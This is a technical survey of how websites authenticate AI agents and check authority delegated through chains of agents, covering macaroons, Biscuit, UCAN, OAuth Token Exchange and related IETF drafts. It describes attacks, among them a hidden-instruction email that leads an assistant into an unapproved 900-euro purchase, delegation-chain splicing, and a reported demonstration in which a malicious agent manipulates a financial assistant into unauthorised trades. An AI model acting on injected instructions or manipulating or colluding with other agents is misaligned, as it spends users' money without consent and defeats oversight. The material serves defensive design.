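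The protocol is already in use, but it isn't a finished standard. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page called for the authentication specification to go to the IETF's steering group by the end of April 2026, but the working group didn't adopt the current draft until September 1. By then, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's browser service for agents were signing their requests, and Google was signing some as an experiment. Visa and Mastercard had also built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Meta began signing some requests around October 12, but few carried a signature by the end of that month.

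Meunier and Major explicitly leave out authorization and delegation. In one of their examples, an agent belonging to another user named Alice fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs its request, and the browser adds a signature that covers the agent's. The website can establish that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act on its behalf.

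The draft also warns that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, so a signature normally identifies a company or a service. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers then see intermediaries but not the users behind them. One partial remedy, reported in Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), is a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. With an identifier like this, an airline could block one abusive customer of the travel assistant and keep serving the rest. The airline would still need other evidence of what each customer had asked for.

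### Why browsers dropped Token Binding

Token Binding, specified in RFC 8471, was an attempt to combine simple keys like DPoP's with the protection of the TLS connection. The browser generates a separate key pair for each site, so users don't have to obtain or choose a certificate. It then signs a value derived from the TLS handshake. Google's *Intent to Implement* explains that the browser sends this signature over HTTP, outside the handshake. The site can then tie its cookies or tokens to the browser's key, and a thief who replays them on another connection can't produce the matching signature.

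Engineers from Google and Microsoft helped write the companion standard, *Token Binding over HTTP* (Popov, Nystroem and colleagues, 2018), and the IETF's record of it mentions support in Google's reverse proxies and in Windows 10. But the standard came out in October 2018, two months after Harper announced in *Intent to Remove* (2018) that Chrome would delete the feature. Chrome had kept it behind a setting for over two years and never turned it on by default.

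Chrome's developers judged that Token Binding's security benefit didn't justify the effort of maintaining it, and fewer than 0.01% of secure requests had tried to use it. Browser extensions and debugging tools also relied on copied cookies working. Brian Campbell, a co-author of both RFC 8705 and the DPoP standard, asked Google to reconsider.

When Microsoft's Edge was about to adopt Chrome's underlying code, Eric Lawrence, who managed Edge's networking features, had to decide what to do about Token Binding. Lawrence (2023), in *Protecting Auth Tokens*, explains that Chrome's version had stored its keys in a plain file next to the cookies, so malware could steal both. The natural alternative was the TPM, a security chip that doesn't release its keys, but some TPMs were so slow that a page could take dozens of seconds to load. Edge eventually stored the keys in a protected area of Windows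 10 and supported Token Binding only for sites that an administrator had listed.

Token Binding also depended on things browsers couldn't control. Many web servers didn't support it, and it failed when a company inspected its employees' traffic with a proxy that terminated their TLS connections. Lawrence notes that these proxies were most common in the regulated industries that most wanted Token Binding. Edge dropped it in version 130. By then Chrome's team was experimenting with Device Bound Session Credentials, in which the browser proves to a site, on request, that it holds a stored key, without tying cookies to the TLS connection.

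Some of these problems matter less for agents. A travel company, for example, controls the software on its own servers and doesn't have to support browser extensions. But its requests still pass through other companies' proxies, and that alone makes it risky to rely on a proof tied to one TLS connection.

### Relayed logins and channel bindings

A proof that isn't tied to the connection has a risk of its own. Suppose the airline uses a simple login in which it sends the agent a random challenge and the agent signs it. A dishonest hotel, which the assistant also deals with, could exploit this:

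1. The assistant connects to the hotel and begins to log in.
2. The hotel opens its own connection to the airline and claims to be the assistant.
3. The airline sends the hotel a challenge. The hotel passes it to the assistant as though it were its own.
4. The assistant signs it, and the hotel sends the signature to the airline.

The airline now accepts the hotel's connection as the assistant's. The private key never left the assistant, and TLS worked correctly on both connections. Mutual TLS resists this relay attack because the client's signature covers the handshake of one particular connection.

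A channel binding gives a login above TLS the same protection. RFC 9266 defines one for TLS 1.3. After the handshake, both ends derive a 32-byte value from the connection's secrets:

cb = TLS-Exporter("EXPORTER-Channel-Binding", "", 32)

The three arguments are, in order, a fixed label, an empty context, and the length in bytes. The assistant signs the airline's challenge together with the value of *cb* from its own connection to the hotel. The airline computes *cb* for its connection to the hotel and gets a different value, so the signature does not verify.

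DPoP stops this version of the attack more simply, because the assistant's proof would contain the hotel's address. But an attacker who can pose as airline.example, for instance with a wrongly issued certificate, would get a proof with the right address and could relay it. Fett and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: when a client both logs in and sends a DPoP proof, the login and the proof are connected only by arriving over the same TLS connection, and an attacker might have copied either one into it. A channel binding would expose the copy. But if the airline uses a reverse proxy, the assistant's *cb* belongs to the connection between the assistant and the proxy, so the proxy has to check the value or pass it on.

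### Choosing a method

The right choice for the airline depends largely on where its TLS connections end.

| Method | Behind a TLS-terminating proxy | Protection of the body | If a thief replays a captured request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | The proxy must forward the certificate | TLS only, as far as the proxy | Fails without the private key |
| DPoP | Works if the application knows its public address | TLS only, as far as the proxy | Works briefly at the same address, unless the server remembers identifiers |
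| HTTP Message Signatures | Work if the proxy leaves the signed parts alone | Covered if the sender signs Content-Digest | Works until the signature expires, unless the server rejects repeats |
| Token Binding | The proxy must check it or pass on its result | TLS only, as far as the proxy | Fails on another connection |
| Channel binding | The proxy must check it or pass on the value | TLS only, as far as the proxy | Fails on another connection |

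If the booking company connects directly to the airline's application, certificate-bound tokens are probably the best choice. They resist replay without requiring the airline to remember anything, and the agent doesn't have to sign each request. If the application is behind a content delivery network, DPoP is easier to run. Orders that cost money justify signing the request body as well, even though this means more work for both sides.

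None of these methods is stronger than the storage of the private key. Hardware can prevent an intruder from copying the key, but malware can still send requests from the victim's machine, using it as a "sock puppet", as Lawrence says of Token Binding. Secure storage mainly limits the damage after the agent's operator has removed the intruder, who then has no copy of the key to keep using.

### A valid order that Alice never approved

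Suppose the airline uses the strictest combination available. Alice's token is tied to the assistant's key, which is stored in secure hardware. Each request includes a fresh nonce and a signature over the whole order. An email with hidden instructions then leads the assistant to order a business-class seat for 900 euros.

The assistant sends Alice's token, which has the scope "tickets:buy", and signs the order. The airline confirms that the token is genuine and current, that the right key signed the request, and that nobody has changed the order or sent it before, so it sells the ticket. Every check was correct, but Alice had approved only one ticket, for at most 400 euros, and nothing the airline checked contained either limit.

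A thief with a copied token can send exactly the same order as an assistant misled by an email. Binding the token to a key stops the thief but not the assistant, because the assistant is the rightful holder. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same point about the identity systems now being built for agents. A site can use them to identify who is making a request, but not to decide whether to allow it.

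The binding also gets in the way of Alice's original plan for the assistant to hand the purchase to a booking agent, because the booking agent can't use a token tied to the assistant's key. If the airline doesn't require a nonce, the assistant could sign a DPoP proof in advance and hand it over with the token. The booking agent could then place an order with any contents it liked, and it would again be impersonating the assistant. To act under its own identity, the booking agent needs a credential tied to its own key, with no more authority than Alice gave the assistant.

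## Credentials that an agent can narrow by itself

The assistant could request such a credential from an authorization server through Token Exchange. Or it could make one itself by restricting the credential it already holds and passing on the result. Proxy certificates allowed this, but only as part of the TLS handshake.

A capability token grants a right directly, so the relying party doesn't have to look up what its holder may do. This is the same idea as Hardy's capability, which *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces to the computer scientists Dennis and Van Horn. An operating system can keep a capability where programs can't edit it, but a token is a string of bytes on a computer the issuer doesn't control, so cryptography has to let the holder narrow the token (attenuation) but not widen it.

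### A chain of tags

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, did this with nothing more than message authentication codes. A macaroon, named as a fancier kind of cookie, consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a single tag. The service that will later receive the macaroon also issues it. It has a secret root key *K*, which it can find again from the identifier, and it computes the tags like this:

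t₀ = MAC(K, identifier)

tᵢ = MAC(tᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

Each tag serves as the key for the next one. Suppose the airline belongs to a group whose members share one ticket server. When Alice opened her account, the server gave her phone a macaroon with the tag *t₀*, good for buying tickets from any airline in the group. On Monday her phone adds three caveats:

1. t₁ = MAC(t₀, "airline = airline.example")
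2. t₂ = MAC(t₁, "price ≤ 400 EUR")
3. t₃ = MAC(t₂, "time < Saturday 00:00")

The phone sends the assistant the identifier, the three caveats and *t₃*, but not the earlier tags. The assistant can narrow the macaroon further for the booking agent by computing *t₄* = MAC(*t₃*, "price ≤ 390 EUR"). Neither step involves the ticket server. Adding a caveat of "price ≤ 500 EUR" would have no effect, because every caveat has to hold.

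To remove the Friday deadline, the assistant would need *t₂*. It has only *t₃*, which is the output of a MAC under the key *t₂*, and a secure MAC doesn't reveal its key. Deleting the caveat from the list doesn't help either, because the server would then compute a different final tag. López-Alt (2013) formally analyzed the construction in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

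On Thursday the ticket server looks up *K*, recomputes the chain, compares the last tag, and checks each caveat against the order. It already has the price by then, so macaroons avoid the timing problem of proxy certificates. The server would reject the 900-euro business-class seat that got past every signature check. It would also reject an order under a caveat it doesn't recognize, because it accepts an order only if it finds every caveat true. This is safer than the default for unknown constraints in Wei's certificates.

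Narrowing also takes very little computation. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues tested, a MAC with SHA-256 took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458 microseconds. An agent can therefore narrow a macaroon before every request, for example to one network address and the next few seconds, so that a thief could do little with a stolen one.

The weakness of macaroons is that a server needs the root key *K* to check one, and anyone who has *K* can compute *t₀* and make a macaroon with no caveats. If the group gave *K* to each of its airlines so that they could check macaroons themselves, any of them could forge Alice's orders at the others. The tags also can't serve as evidence in a dispute, because the ticket server could have made them all.

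The airlines can avoid this by asking the issuer to check the token. Madden (2024) describes macaroons that work as OAuth access tokens, with caveats in standard fields such as scope, audience and expiry. A service sends the token to the authorization server, which applies the caveats before it answers. The airlines then don't need the key, but they must contact the authorization server for every check. Madden also gives reasons not to use macaroons, including the lack of a standard and a de facto standard library that few people like.

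### Conditions that somebody else confirms

A macaroon is a bearer token unless a caveat makes it something else. The most original part of the design is the third-party caveat, which requires confirmation from another service. Suppose the assistant wants its macaroon to work only for the booking agent, and both of them use the login service login.example:

1. The assistant picks a random key *c*. It encrypts *c* and the condition "sender = booking-agent" so that only the login service can read them. It encrypts *c* again under the macaroon's current tag, which the ticket server can recompute. Both encrypted strings go into the new caveat.
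2. The booking agent sends the first string to the login service. The service decrypts it, authenticates the agent, and returns a second macaroon whose chain of tags starts from *c*. This macaroon may last only seconds.
3. The booking agent ties the second macaroon to the first by hashing their tags together, and sends both with the order. Without this step, a dishonest service that received the second macaroon could use it elsewhere.
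4. The ticket server decrypts its own copy of *c* and verifies the second macaroon with it.

The ticket server and the login service need no relationship with each other, and the ticket server doesn't learn whom the login service authenticated. Birgisson and colleagues count this as a privacy gain, but it is a drawback for an airline that wants to know which software is acting.

A caveat could also tie the macaroon to the booking agent's key by requiring a signature that verifies under that key. But caveats can't be removed. If Alice's phone had already tied the macaroon to the assistant's key, the booking agent would need the assistant's signature on every order as well as its own. Tying the macaroon to a key therefore has to wait until the last step of delegation, and until then anyone who copies the macaroon can use it.

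### Public keys instead of a shared one

Biscuit, a token format that grew out of work at the hosting company Clever Cloud, keeps the chain but replaces the MACs with public-key signatures. The Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* documents the format. The issuer uses its root key to sign the token's first block together with a new public key, and includes the matching private key with the token. To narrow the token, the holder writes another block, generates another key pair, and uses the private key that came with the token to sign the block and the new public key. It then passes on the longer token with the new private key in place of the old one. A recipient can't remove the last block, because signing a replacement takes a private key that the previous holder didn't pass on. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can add to it.

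Airlines can check a Biscuit with the issuer's public key but can't forge one, so the group doesn't need a shared ticket server.

The restrictions changed too. As Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains, a macaroon caveat is just an array of bytes, and every service has to invent its own way to write and test conditions. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules. Alice's order could look like this:

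| Block | Added by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The airline group | right("alice-account", "buy") |
| 1 | Alice's phone | check if airline("airline.example"); check if price($p), $p <= 400; check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-12T00:00:00Z |
| 2 | The assistant | check if price($p), $p <= 390 |

The airline adds facts about the actual request, such as price(380), and every check has to succeed. It also applies its own policy, such as allowing a purchase if the token contains the right to buy. It evaluates this policy using only the first block and its own facts, so if the assistant wrote a right to close Alice's account into block 2, the airline would ignore that right.

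In the Eclipse Foundation's example, a Biscuit token with four rights takes 249 bytes, and 385 after the holder adds a check. Biscuit is still a bearer token. Its throwaway keys show that the chain of blocks is intact, but not who wrote each block or who is presenting the token.

### Delegations with named recipients

UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) identifies the recipient at every step. Each delegation is a separate signed object, much like an SPKI certificate. It identifies an issuer, a recipient, and a subject, who is the party whose authority is at stake:

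| Field | Alice's delegation | The assistant's delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Alice | Assistant |
| Recipient | Assistant | Booking agent |
| Subject | Alice | Alice |
| Command | /ticket/buy | /ticket/buy |
| Policy | ["==", ".airline", "airline.example"], ["<=", ".price", 400] | ["<=", ".price", 390] |
| Expires | Friday | Thursday |

The booking agent signs the order with its own private key and presents both delegations as proofs. The airline verifies the signatures, confirms that the recipient of each delegation issued the next one, and checks the order against both policies. If the order has no price field, the price comparison fails and the airline rejects the order. A thief who copies the delegations can't use them without the booking agent's private key.

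Storacha, a storage service, describes a nested form in which the sender puts the proof tokens inside the request token. The current UCAN specification, a release candidate for version 1.0, keeps the proof tokens separate, and the request lists them.

The drawback is that Alice needs a key pair, and the airline has to know that her key may charge her account. With macaroons and Biscuit, her phone only has to keep a token secret.

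### The Agent Identity Protocol

Macaroons predate today's AI agents by a decade. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests adapting them or Biscuits into "Delegation Capability Tokens". An agent would wrap its access to a Google Drive server in a token that permits only reading, and only in one project's folder. Each later agent in the chain could add restrictions for its own subcontractors. The paper describes the idea in one paragraph, as an illustration, and doesn't specify a protocol.

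Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, does specify one and supplies code in Python and Rust. The Agent Identity Protocol has a compact form, an ordinary signed JWT for a single hop, and a chained form built on Biscuit. The chained form has three types of block:

- The *authority* block comes from the person or system that starts the chain. It contains the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time, and a maximum number of delegations, by default three.
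- A *delegation* block names the agent that delegates and the one that receives, narrows the permissions, and has to give a reason.
- A *completion* block is optional. The agent that did the work records a hash of the result and what it cost.

This covers more of the airline's six questions than plain Biscuit does, because the token identifies the intermediaries. Each agent is supposed to sign its delegation block with its own key. This signature must be added to Biscuit's ordinary ones, which come from throwaway keys. Without it, the names in a block are unverified.

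Prakash measured 340 to 380 bytes for each delegation. A token with five delegations was under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to verify. In a test of 100 MCP tool calls per setup, the average call took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication and 0.52 with the compact form, an increase of 0.22. The chained form added 0.18. These figures include the cryptography but no real network delay, because the client and server were on the same laptop. When two agents also called a language model, the protocol accounted for 2.35 of about 2,750 milliseconds, too little to make speed an obstacle.

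The security test is weaker evidence. The protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but Prakash designed the attacks, and they were six types repeated 100 times each:

| Attack | Plain signed JWT | AIP |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the granted scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more often than allowed | Accepted | Rejected |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
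| Using a token signed with an unrelated key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating without giving a reason | Accepted | Rejected |
| Altering a character of the token | Rejected | Rejected |

Each of these attacks breaks a rule that the software explicitly checks, so the result shows that the checks work. Repeating the attacks 100 times adds little. The two that only AIP caught break rules that the plain JWT setup didn't have. An agent that wants to hide its purpose can satisfy the last of those rules by entering any reason.

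The test left out the attacks that matter most to Alice. Prakash acknowledges that the token doesn't stop a thief from replaying it before it expires, agents from colluding within their permissions, or an agent from using a permitted tool for a harmful purpose. The server doesn't check that the caller holds the key of the agent named in the last block, so in practice this is a bearer token too. The budget is only a limit written in the token. The server doesn't add up what the agent has spent, and Prakash leaves that to the surrounding software.

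### What Token Exchange does record

Prakash argues for a new protocol partly by comparing it with others, but two of the claims about UCAN are wrong or out of date. Prakash says that UCAN can't express conditions, budgets or time limits, but its current specification allows conditions that compare a price with a number and requires every delegation to have an expiry field. UCAN also accepts a public key as an identifier, so it doesn't need the blockchain infrastructure that Prakash attributes to it.

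The other is that exchanging an OAuth token produces a new one "with no record of the original authorization chain". But nested *act* claims can provide that record under RFC 8693, the Token Exchange standard. A token for the booking agent could contain

"act": {"sub": "booking-agent", "act": {"sub": "travel-assistant"}}

with Alice as its subject, though a server may also issue tokens without such a record.

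Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a better version of the objection in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. They point out that *act* identifies the actors but not the limits that applied at each step, and that the authorization server writes it without any signature from the agent that delegated. The IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026) adds that the earlier actors are listed for information only and can't be used to enforce narrowing. An airline can see from such a token that the travel assistant was involved, but can't check that the assistant passed on 390 of its 400 euros, or that it agreed to pass on anything. Prakash is right about another limitation, that the holder of an ordinary OAuth token can't narrow it without going back to the server.

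### What the issuer no longer sees

Narrowing a token offline solves the problem that Token Exchange left for Alice's order. Her assistant can involve a booking agent Alice has never heard of while she is offline, and no authorization server has to recognize all three companies. It also avoids the kind of overload that occurred at the physics grids' central token services. An agent can also narrow its own access. Before its language model reads an untrusted web page, the assistant can put Alice's token out of the model's reach and leave it a token that only permits flight searches.

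A central issuer takes part in each delegation as it happens, so it can refuse a token to a booking agent with a bad record and count the tokens it issues. When the assistant narrows a token by itself, the issuer may have no record of the booking agent until the order arrives, or may never have one.

The serious problem is that limiting each token doesn't limit their total. Suppose the assistant gives ten booking agents a token each, all with Alice's ceiling of 400 euros. Each token correctly narrows the original, but together they permit 4,000 euros of spending. A rule that compares each token with its parent can't detect this. A single ticket server can, because macaroons derived from the same original have the same identifier, and the server can record that it has already sold a ticket under that identifier. Ten airlines that verify Biscuits independently would have to share such a record,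 which would bring back a central service.

Zou and colleagues keep one from the start. In InterSAGE, a registry signs a credential with the maximum set of permissions for each agent. When agents *A* and *B* work together, their session gets

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_max(A) ∩ S_max(B)

where *S_policy* is what the responding agent's own rules allow. A mistake in those rules can't give the session more than the two credentials permit. An agent can also create a child agent with a subset of its own permissions, but this goes through the registry as well, so it isn't offline narrowing.

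The formula fits a team of similar agents better than it fits Alice's case, because people often hire a specialist to do something they can't do themselves. If the booking agent may issue tickets and the travel assistant may not, the intersection excludes issuing tickets. The assistant can't make the booking agent its child either, because a child must belong to the same organization as its parent. Neither set covers Alice's 400 euros unless somebody adds it. The paper describes an architecture and leaves performance measurements to later publications.

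*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) is designed for the opposite extreme, disaster zones and damaged networks where a verifier may have no connection at all. Everything the verifier needs is in signed tokens of four types. An attestation states a fact, a vouch endorses another token and can limit its scope, a revocation cancels an earlier statement, and a burn ends an identity. The rights at the end of a chain are the intersection of the scopes along it. The verifier considers only the tokens it has, so a revocation that hasn't reached it has no effect. An airline with a working internet connection doesn't have to accept this limitation, though a relief worker at a checkpoint may.

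All these designs also need the parties to agree on what a restriction means. Birgisson and colleagues say that services need a common library of well-known caveats, and UCAN requires the service that carries out a command to be able to interpret it. A policy language defines only how to write a limit. If Alice's phone writes "price" and the airline calls the same thing "fare", the order fails, which is inconvenient but safe. If both write "price" but the airline leaves out taxes, a ticket that costs 460 euros with taxes can pass a 400-euro limit. A central issuer can define such terms for the services it covers, but an assistant that adds a restriction on its own has to know how the airline will interpret it, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

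Inside one company, where a single service issues and checks the tokens, few options are simpler than macaroons. Between companies, there are strong reasons to use public keys and to keep an issuer at the start of the chain. Recent drafts are moving roughly in that direction. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* builds on OAuth access tokens and links each one to its parent, so that a service can check offline that authority only narrowed along the chain. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts a chain of successively narrower grants in an HTTP header and requires the verifier to check every link.

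## Checking authority that has passed through several agents

By the time the booking agent's order reaches the airline on Thursday, Alice's authority has passed from her to the travel assistant and then to the booking agent. The airline has never dealt with the assistant, and the second handover took place between two other companies. To decide whether to fill the order, the airline's server has to check three things separately.

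### Sender, origin and scope

1. Who sent this request? The server verifies that the booking agent's key produced the signature or proof that came with the order, and that the order is recent and meant for this airline.
2. Where did the authority start? The server goes back to the first grant and checks that its signer has the right to let others use Alice's account. The signer could be Alice herself or an authorization server that the airline trusts with her account.
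3. Did the authority grow on the way? The server compares each grant with the one before it, then compares the order with the last grant.

The condition for the third check is

Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ for every hop *i*

where a grant's scope is the set of all requests it permits. A later grant passes only if the earlier one permits everything that it permits. A ceiling of 390 euros at airline.example fits inside Alice's ceiling of 400 euros at the same airline. A ceiling of 390 euros at any airline does not, even though the amount is lower.

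Proxy certificates avoid this comparison by taking the intersection of all the policies, which makes an oversized grant harmless. Rejecting the grant has the advantage of alerting the airline that somebody tried to pass on more authority than they had. Either way, the server needs the limits from every hop. With only the last grant, it can't determine whether the assistant lowered a 400-euro limit to 390 or raised a 40-euro limit to 390.

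The three results must also be consistent with each other, because otherwise an attacker could combine one party's genuine signature with another party's genuine grant. The recipient of each grant must be the issuer of the next, and the recipient of the last must be the sender the server has just authenticated. The limits the server applies to the order must be the ones the signatures cover.

### What a nested actor claim is good for

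With OAuth's Token Exchange, the airline receives a single signed token with nested actor claims instead of separate grants. The outermost *act* claim identifies the current actor, the booking agent, and the innermost identifies the first actor, the travel assistant.

Jones and colleagues require any service that receives a token, such as the airline, to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors listed in the token "are informational only". The airline can therefore refuse an order because it doesn't trust the booking agent, but the standard gives it no basis for refusing an order because that order came through the travel assistant.

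That restriction makes sense because a nested claim is little more than a name that the actor hasn't signed. The airline learns the current actor's name for the first of the three checks, but needs a key binding to confirm that this actor sent the request. It relies on the authorization server's assertion for the second. The third requires it to trust that the server compared the earlier scopes, because it receives only the final one.

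*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to write these claims. In the draft's example, which is close to the one here, a user called Alice authorizes an AI agent to book a business trip, and the request passes from her employer's systems to a booking provider and then to that provider's internal tools. Each actor needs an issuer as well as a name, because "booking-agent" may be a different program at another company. The claim should also classify the actor, for instance as a service or an AI agent. For sensitive requests, McGuinness recommends that the relying party check whether this actor may act for this person.

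The draft does not standardize how the relying party reaches that decision. McGuinness also warns that an issuer does not authenticate earlier actors by copying them into a new token. The profile would make the history easier for different companies to read but would not make it more reliable.

### Joining two histories

In *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, posted to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported that an agent could get an honest authorization server to sign a false delegation history.

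Suppose an attacker controls Alice's travel assistant. Bob's employer uses an office assistant that passes some of its work to a rebooking agent, which the airline allows to change the names on tickets. All these agents get their tokens from the same server. The attack then goes like this:

1. The travel assistant already holds a token with Alice as its subject and the assistant as its actor.
2. It obtains the rebooking agent's credential, perhaps from a log on a platform that hosts both agents.
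3. It requests a token exchange, sending Alice's token as the subject token and the rebooking agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server validates each token, finds both genuine, and signs a new one that contains

"sub": "alice", "act": {"sub": "rebooking-agent", "act": {"sub": "travel-assistant"}}

According to this token, Alice's assistant handed a job to the rebooking agent, which has in fact only ever worked for Bob. The server followed the standard, which requires it to validate each token by the rules for that token's type but does not require it to check that the two tokens belong to the same job.

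Chhaya also describes a version in which the second agent cooperates by logging in to the server itself and giving the resulting credential to the first. This is less clearly a forgery, because two agents that agree to share a job really have delegated it, though they may not have been allowed to. The version with a stolen credential works only if the server accepts that credential from anyone who holds a copy. A server that required the sender to prove it holds the rebooking agent's key would stop the thief, but not two cooperating agents.

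The attacker already had Alice's token, so the splice adds only the rebooking agent's name. At the least, the airline's log will record the wrong agent as responsible. If the airline gives the rebooking agent special rights, the attacker may also gain those, depending on the scope in the new token. A server that carried over only "tickets:buy" into the new token would still prevent a name change. Similarly, in one of Chhaya's scenarios, a software build agent passes a job to a production rollback agent that normally acts only during incidents, after extra approvals. The false history makes it look as though a routine release could use the rollback agent without those approvals.

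### Whose fault is a spliced chain?

Chhaya expected specification authors to reply that the history is only informational, so any service that relies on it has made its own mistake. Chhaya answers that people will use it whatever the standard says, because auditors want to know who authorized an action and whether a human was involved. A false history can then lead auditors to blame the wrong party, even if it never affects access.

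The rebooking agent is the *current* actor in the spliced token, so the rule about earlier actors doesn't cover its entry, which is the most damaging one. The standard allows the airline to consider the current actor when it decides on access.

Another expected objection is that OAuth assumes a trustworthy token server. Chhaya replies that the server in this attack is trustworthy, and that a compromised client has given it valid tokens that don't belong together. The server still has to decide which exchanges to allow, and should be designed on the assumption that some of its clients will be compromised, even if the attack can fairly be called misuse by the client. The problem is harder when a chain crosses several companies, because each server trusts the history it receives from the previous one and none can observe the whole chain.

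Chhaya also anticipated the argument that loosely connected histories are useful because they let a server leave out an actor for privacy. In Chhaya's view, a server that removes an actor should leave a signed mark in its place. Otherwise the airline can't distinguish an honest omission from a splice.

On March 12, 2026, Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services disputed Chhaya's comparison with the Entra ID flaw on the mailing list. Lombardo argued that the flaw resulted from an unsigned outer token and a missing tenant check, and had nothing to do with how a token connects a subject to an actor. In reply, Chhaya conceded that the connection to the flaw was weaker than first presented.

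Lombardo mainly argued that each authorization server has to judge for itself whether an agent may pass authority on. AI agents choose their path as they go, so a server issuing a token can't know which other agents will be involved, and one rule would not suit every deployment. Chhaya accepted this for complicated cases, but answered that implementers can weigh only the risks they know about. As far as Chhaya knew, no mainstream authorization server checked the integrity of delegation chains, because nobody had told the developers to look. By then, Chhaya had narrowed the request and was asking only for the attacks to be named.

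That is a modest request, and the two held similar views. Lombardo agreed that implementers need more security guidance and that somebody should standardize chains of actors, though in a separate document.

### Naming the next agent in advance

Token Exchange's *may_act* claim, which names who may act for Alice, offers some protection. If it names the booking agent, the server can stop the splice by refusing the rebooking agent's credential.

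However, servers don't have to include the claim or enforce it. It also identifies an agent, not a job, so if the attacker stole a credential that the booking agent was using for Bob, the name would match and the server could still join that credential to Alice's token. Whoever issues Alice's token must also know the next agent in advance, but Alice's assistant chose the booking agent after she had gone offline. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a draft about agents that act for users, pointed out on the list that naming every possible agent would make tokens enormous and require perfect foresight.

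Dissanayaka suggested authorizing one hop at a time. When the assistant finds a booking agent, the assistant asks the server for a token addressed to that agent. Before issuing the token, the server applies a policy, such as accepting only highly trusted agents, or asks Alice. In the next exchange, the server requires the subject token's audience to match the name in the actor token, so only the booking agent can use the subject token.

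Chhaya supports this, but considers the first step essential. Without it, the assistant could request a token addressed to the rebooking agent and have the server prepare the splice for it. In practice, though, a token with several audiences would match several agents, and one with no audience would leave nothing to compare. A large service may also run dozens of copies of an agent, each with a slightly different name, so the server has to know which names belong to the same agent.

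The check also makes every handover depend on the authorization server again, so an outage would stop agents from passing work to each other. While Alice is offline, the server can't consult her and has to apply a policy written earlier.

### Signatures for every hop

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define rules for extending an actor chain from one exchange to the next. In their June draft, each job keeps the same identifier throughout. An agent joins the chain when it acts toward the next party, not when it merely receives a token.

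The draft offers two kinds of evidence. In a *declared* chain, the authorization servers vouch for the history. In a *verified* chain, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and a cumulative cryptographic commitment ties that step to the ones before it. If Alice's chain were verified, a copy of the rebooking agent's login credential would not be enough to splice it, because the attacker would also need that agent to sign a step in Alice's job. An attacker with the agent's signing key or its cooperation could still splice the chain.

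Either kind can disclose the full list of actors, a selection, or only the current one, which makes six profiles. Companies may not want to reveal their suppliers to everyone downstream. But an airline that wants to reject orders that passed through a particular agent needs to see that part of the history, and Prasad and colleagues note that the current actor alone isn't enough for such decisions. An optional acknowledgment lets a recipient sign that it accepted responsibility for a hop, much like the acceptance Lampson and colleagues required before an assistant could act for Alice.

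An IETF draft on actor receipts, a companion to McGuinness's profile, specifies a signed receipt for each hop. The linked receipts show which issuer added each actor and which key the token was tied to at the time, so the airline doesn't have to rely on the latest issuer alone. This would help if a later server invented an earlier hop. It would help less against Chhaya's attack, in which an honest issuer adds the false hop and would presumably give it a receipt too.

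The airline can know which agents took part without knowing whether one of them passed on too much authority. Prasad and colleagues leave business authorization out of their profiles. Liu and colleagues propose an ordered list of delegation records that accompanies the actor claims, to record the limits that *act* omits. WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* describes another draft, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, which defines types of limits that software can compare. A relying party can then check that each hop's permissions are equal to or narrower than the previous hop's, without contacting the server that started the chain.

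Even with both kinds of evidence, an agent may misuse authority it received properly. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, recounts a demonstration by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Over several messages, a malicious research assistant manipulated a financial assistant into making stock trades the user had not approved. The financial assistant was a legitimate member of the chain, so a complete and correctly signed history would not have exposed the problem.

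### Inside one company and across its border

The airline has its own delegation chain. Its public server passes Alice's order to a seat inventory service, which may call a payment service. Each needs information about what the order was for, but they all belong to the airline, so they don't need evidence that would convince an outsider.

Transaction Tokens are meant for this situation. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes them as short-lived signed JWTs that record who started a transaction, its purpose and its parameters. They apply within one *trust domain*, roughly the set of systems that one organization runs under common rules. The airline could issue a token for one ticket at 380 euros in Alice's name, and its payment service could compare the charge with that amount before taking the money.

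The airline shouldn't send such a token to a partner, because it may reveal internal systems and other private details. In a draft from summer 2026, the service instead gives the Transaction Token to its own authorization server, which removes whatever the partner doesn't need and issues a *grant* addressed to the partner's authorization server. That server validates the grant and issues an access token for the partner's services.

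The second half of this procedure comes from a more general standard called identity chaining. An agent exchanges its token for such a grant at its own organization's authorization server, then exchanges the grant for an access token at the other organization's server. The IETF's steering group approved the standard in summer 2026, after Hallam-Baker (2026) had found issues in an earlier revision during a security review. It gives the booking company a standard way to pass Alice's identity to the airline. But the airline must have agreed beforehand to trust the booking company's server to report correctly who authorized the order.

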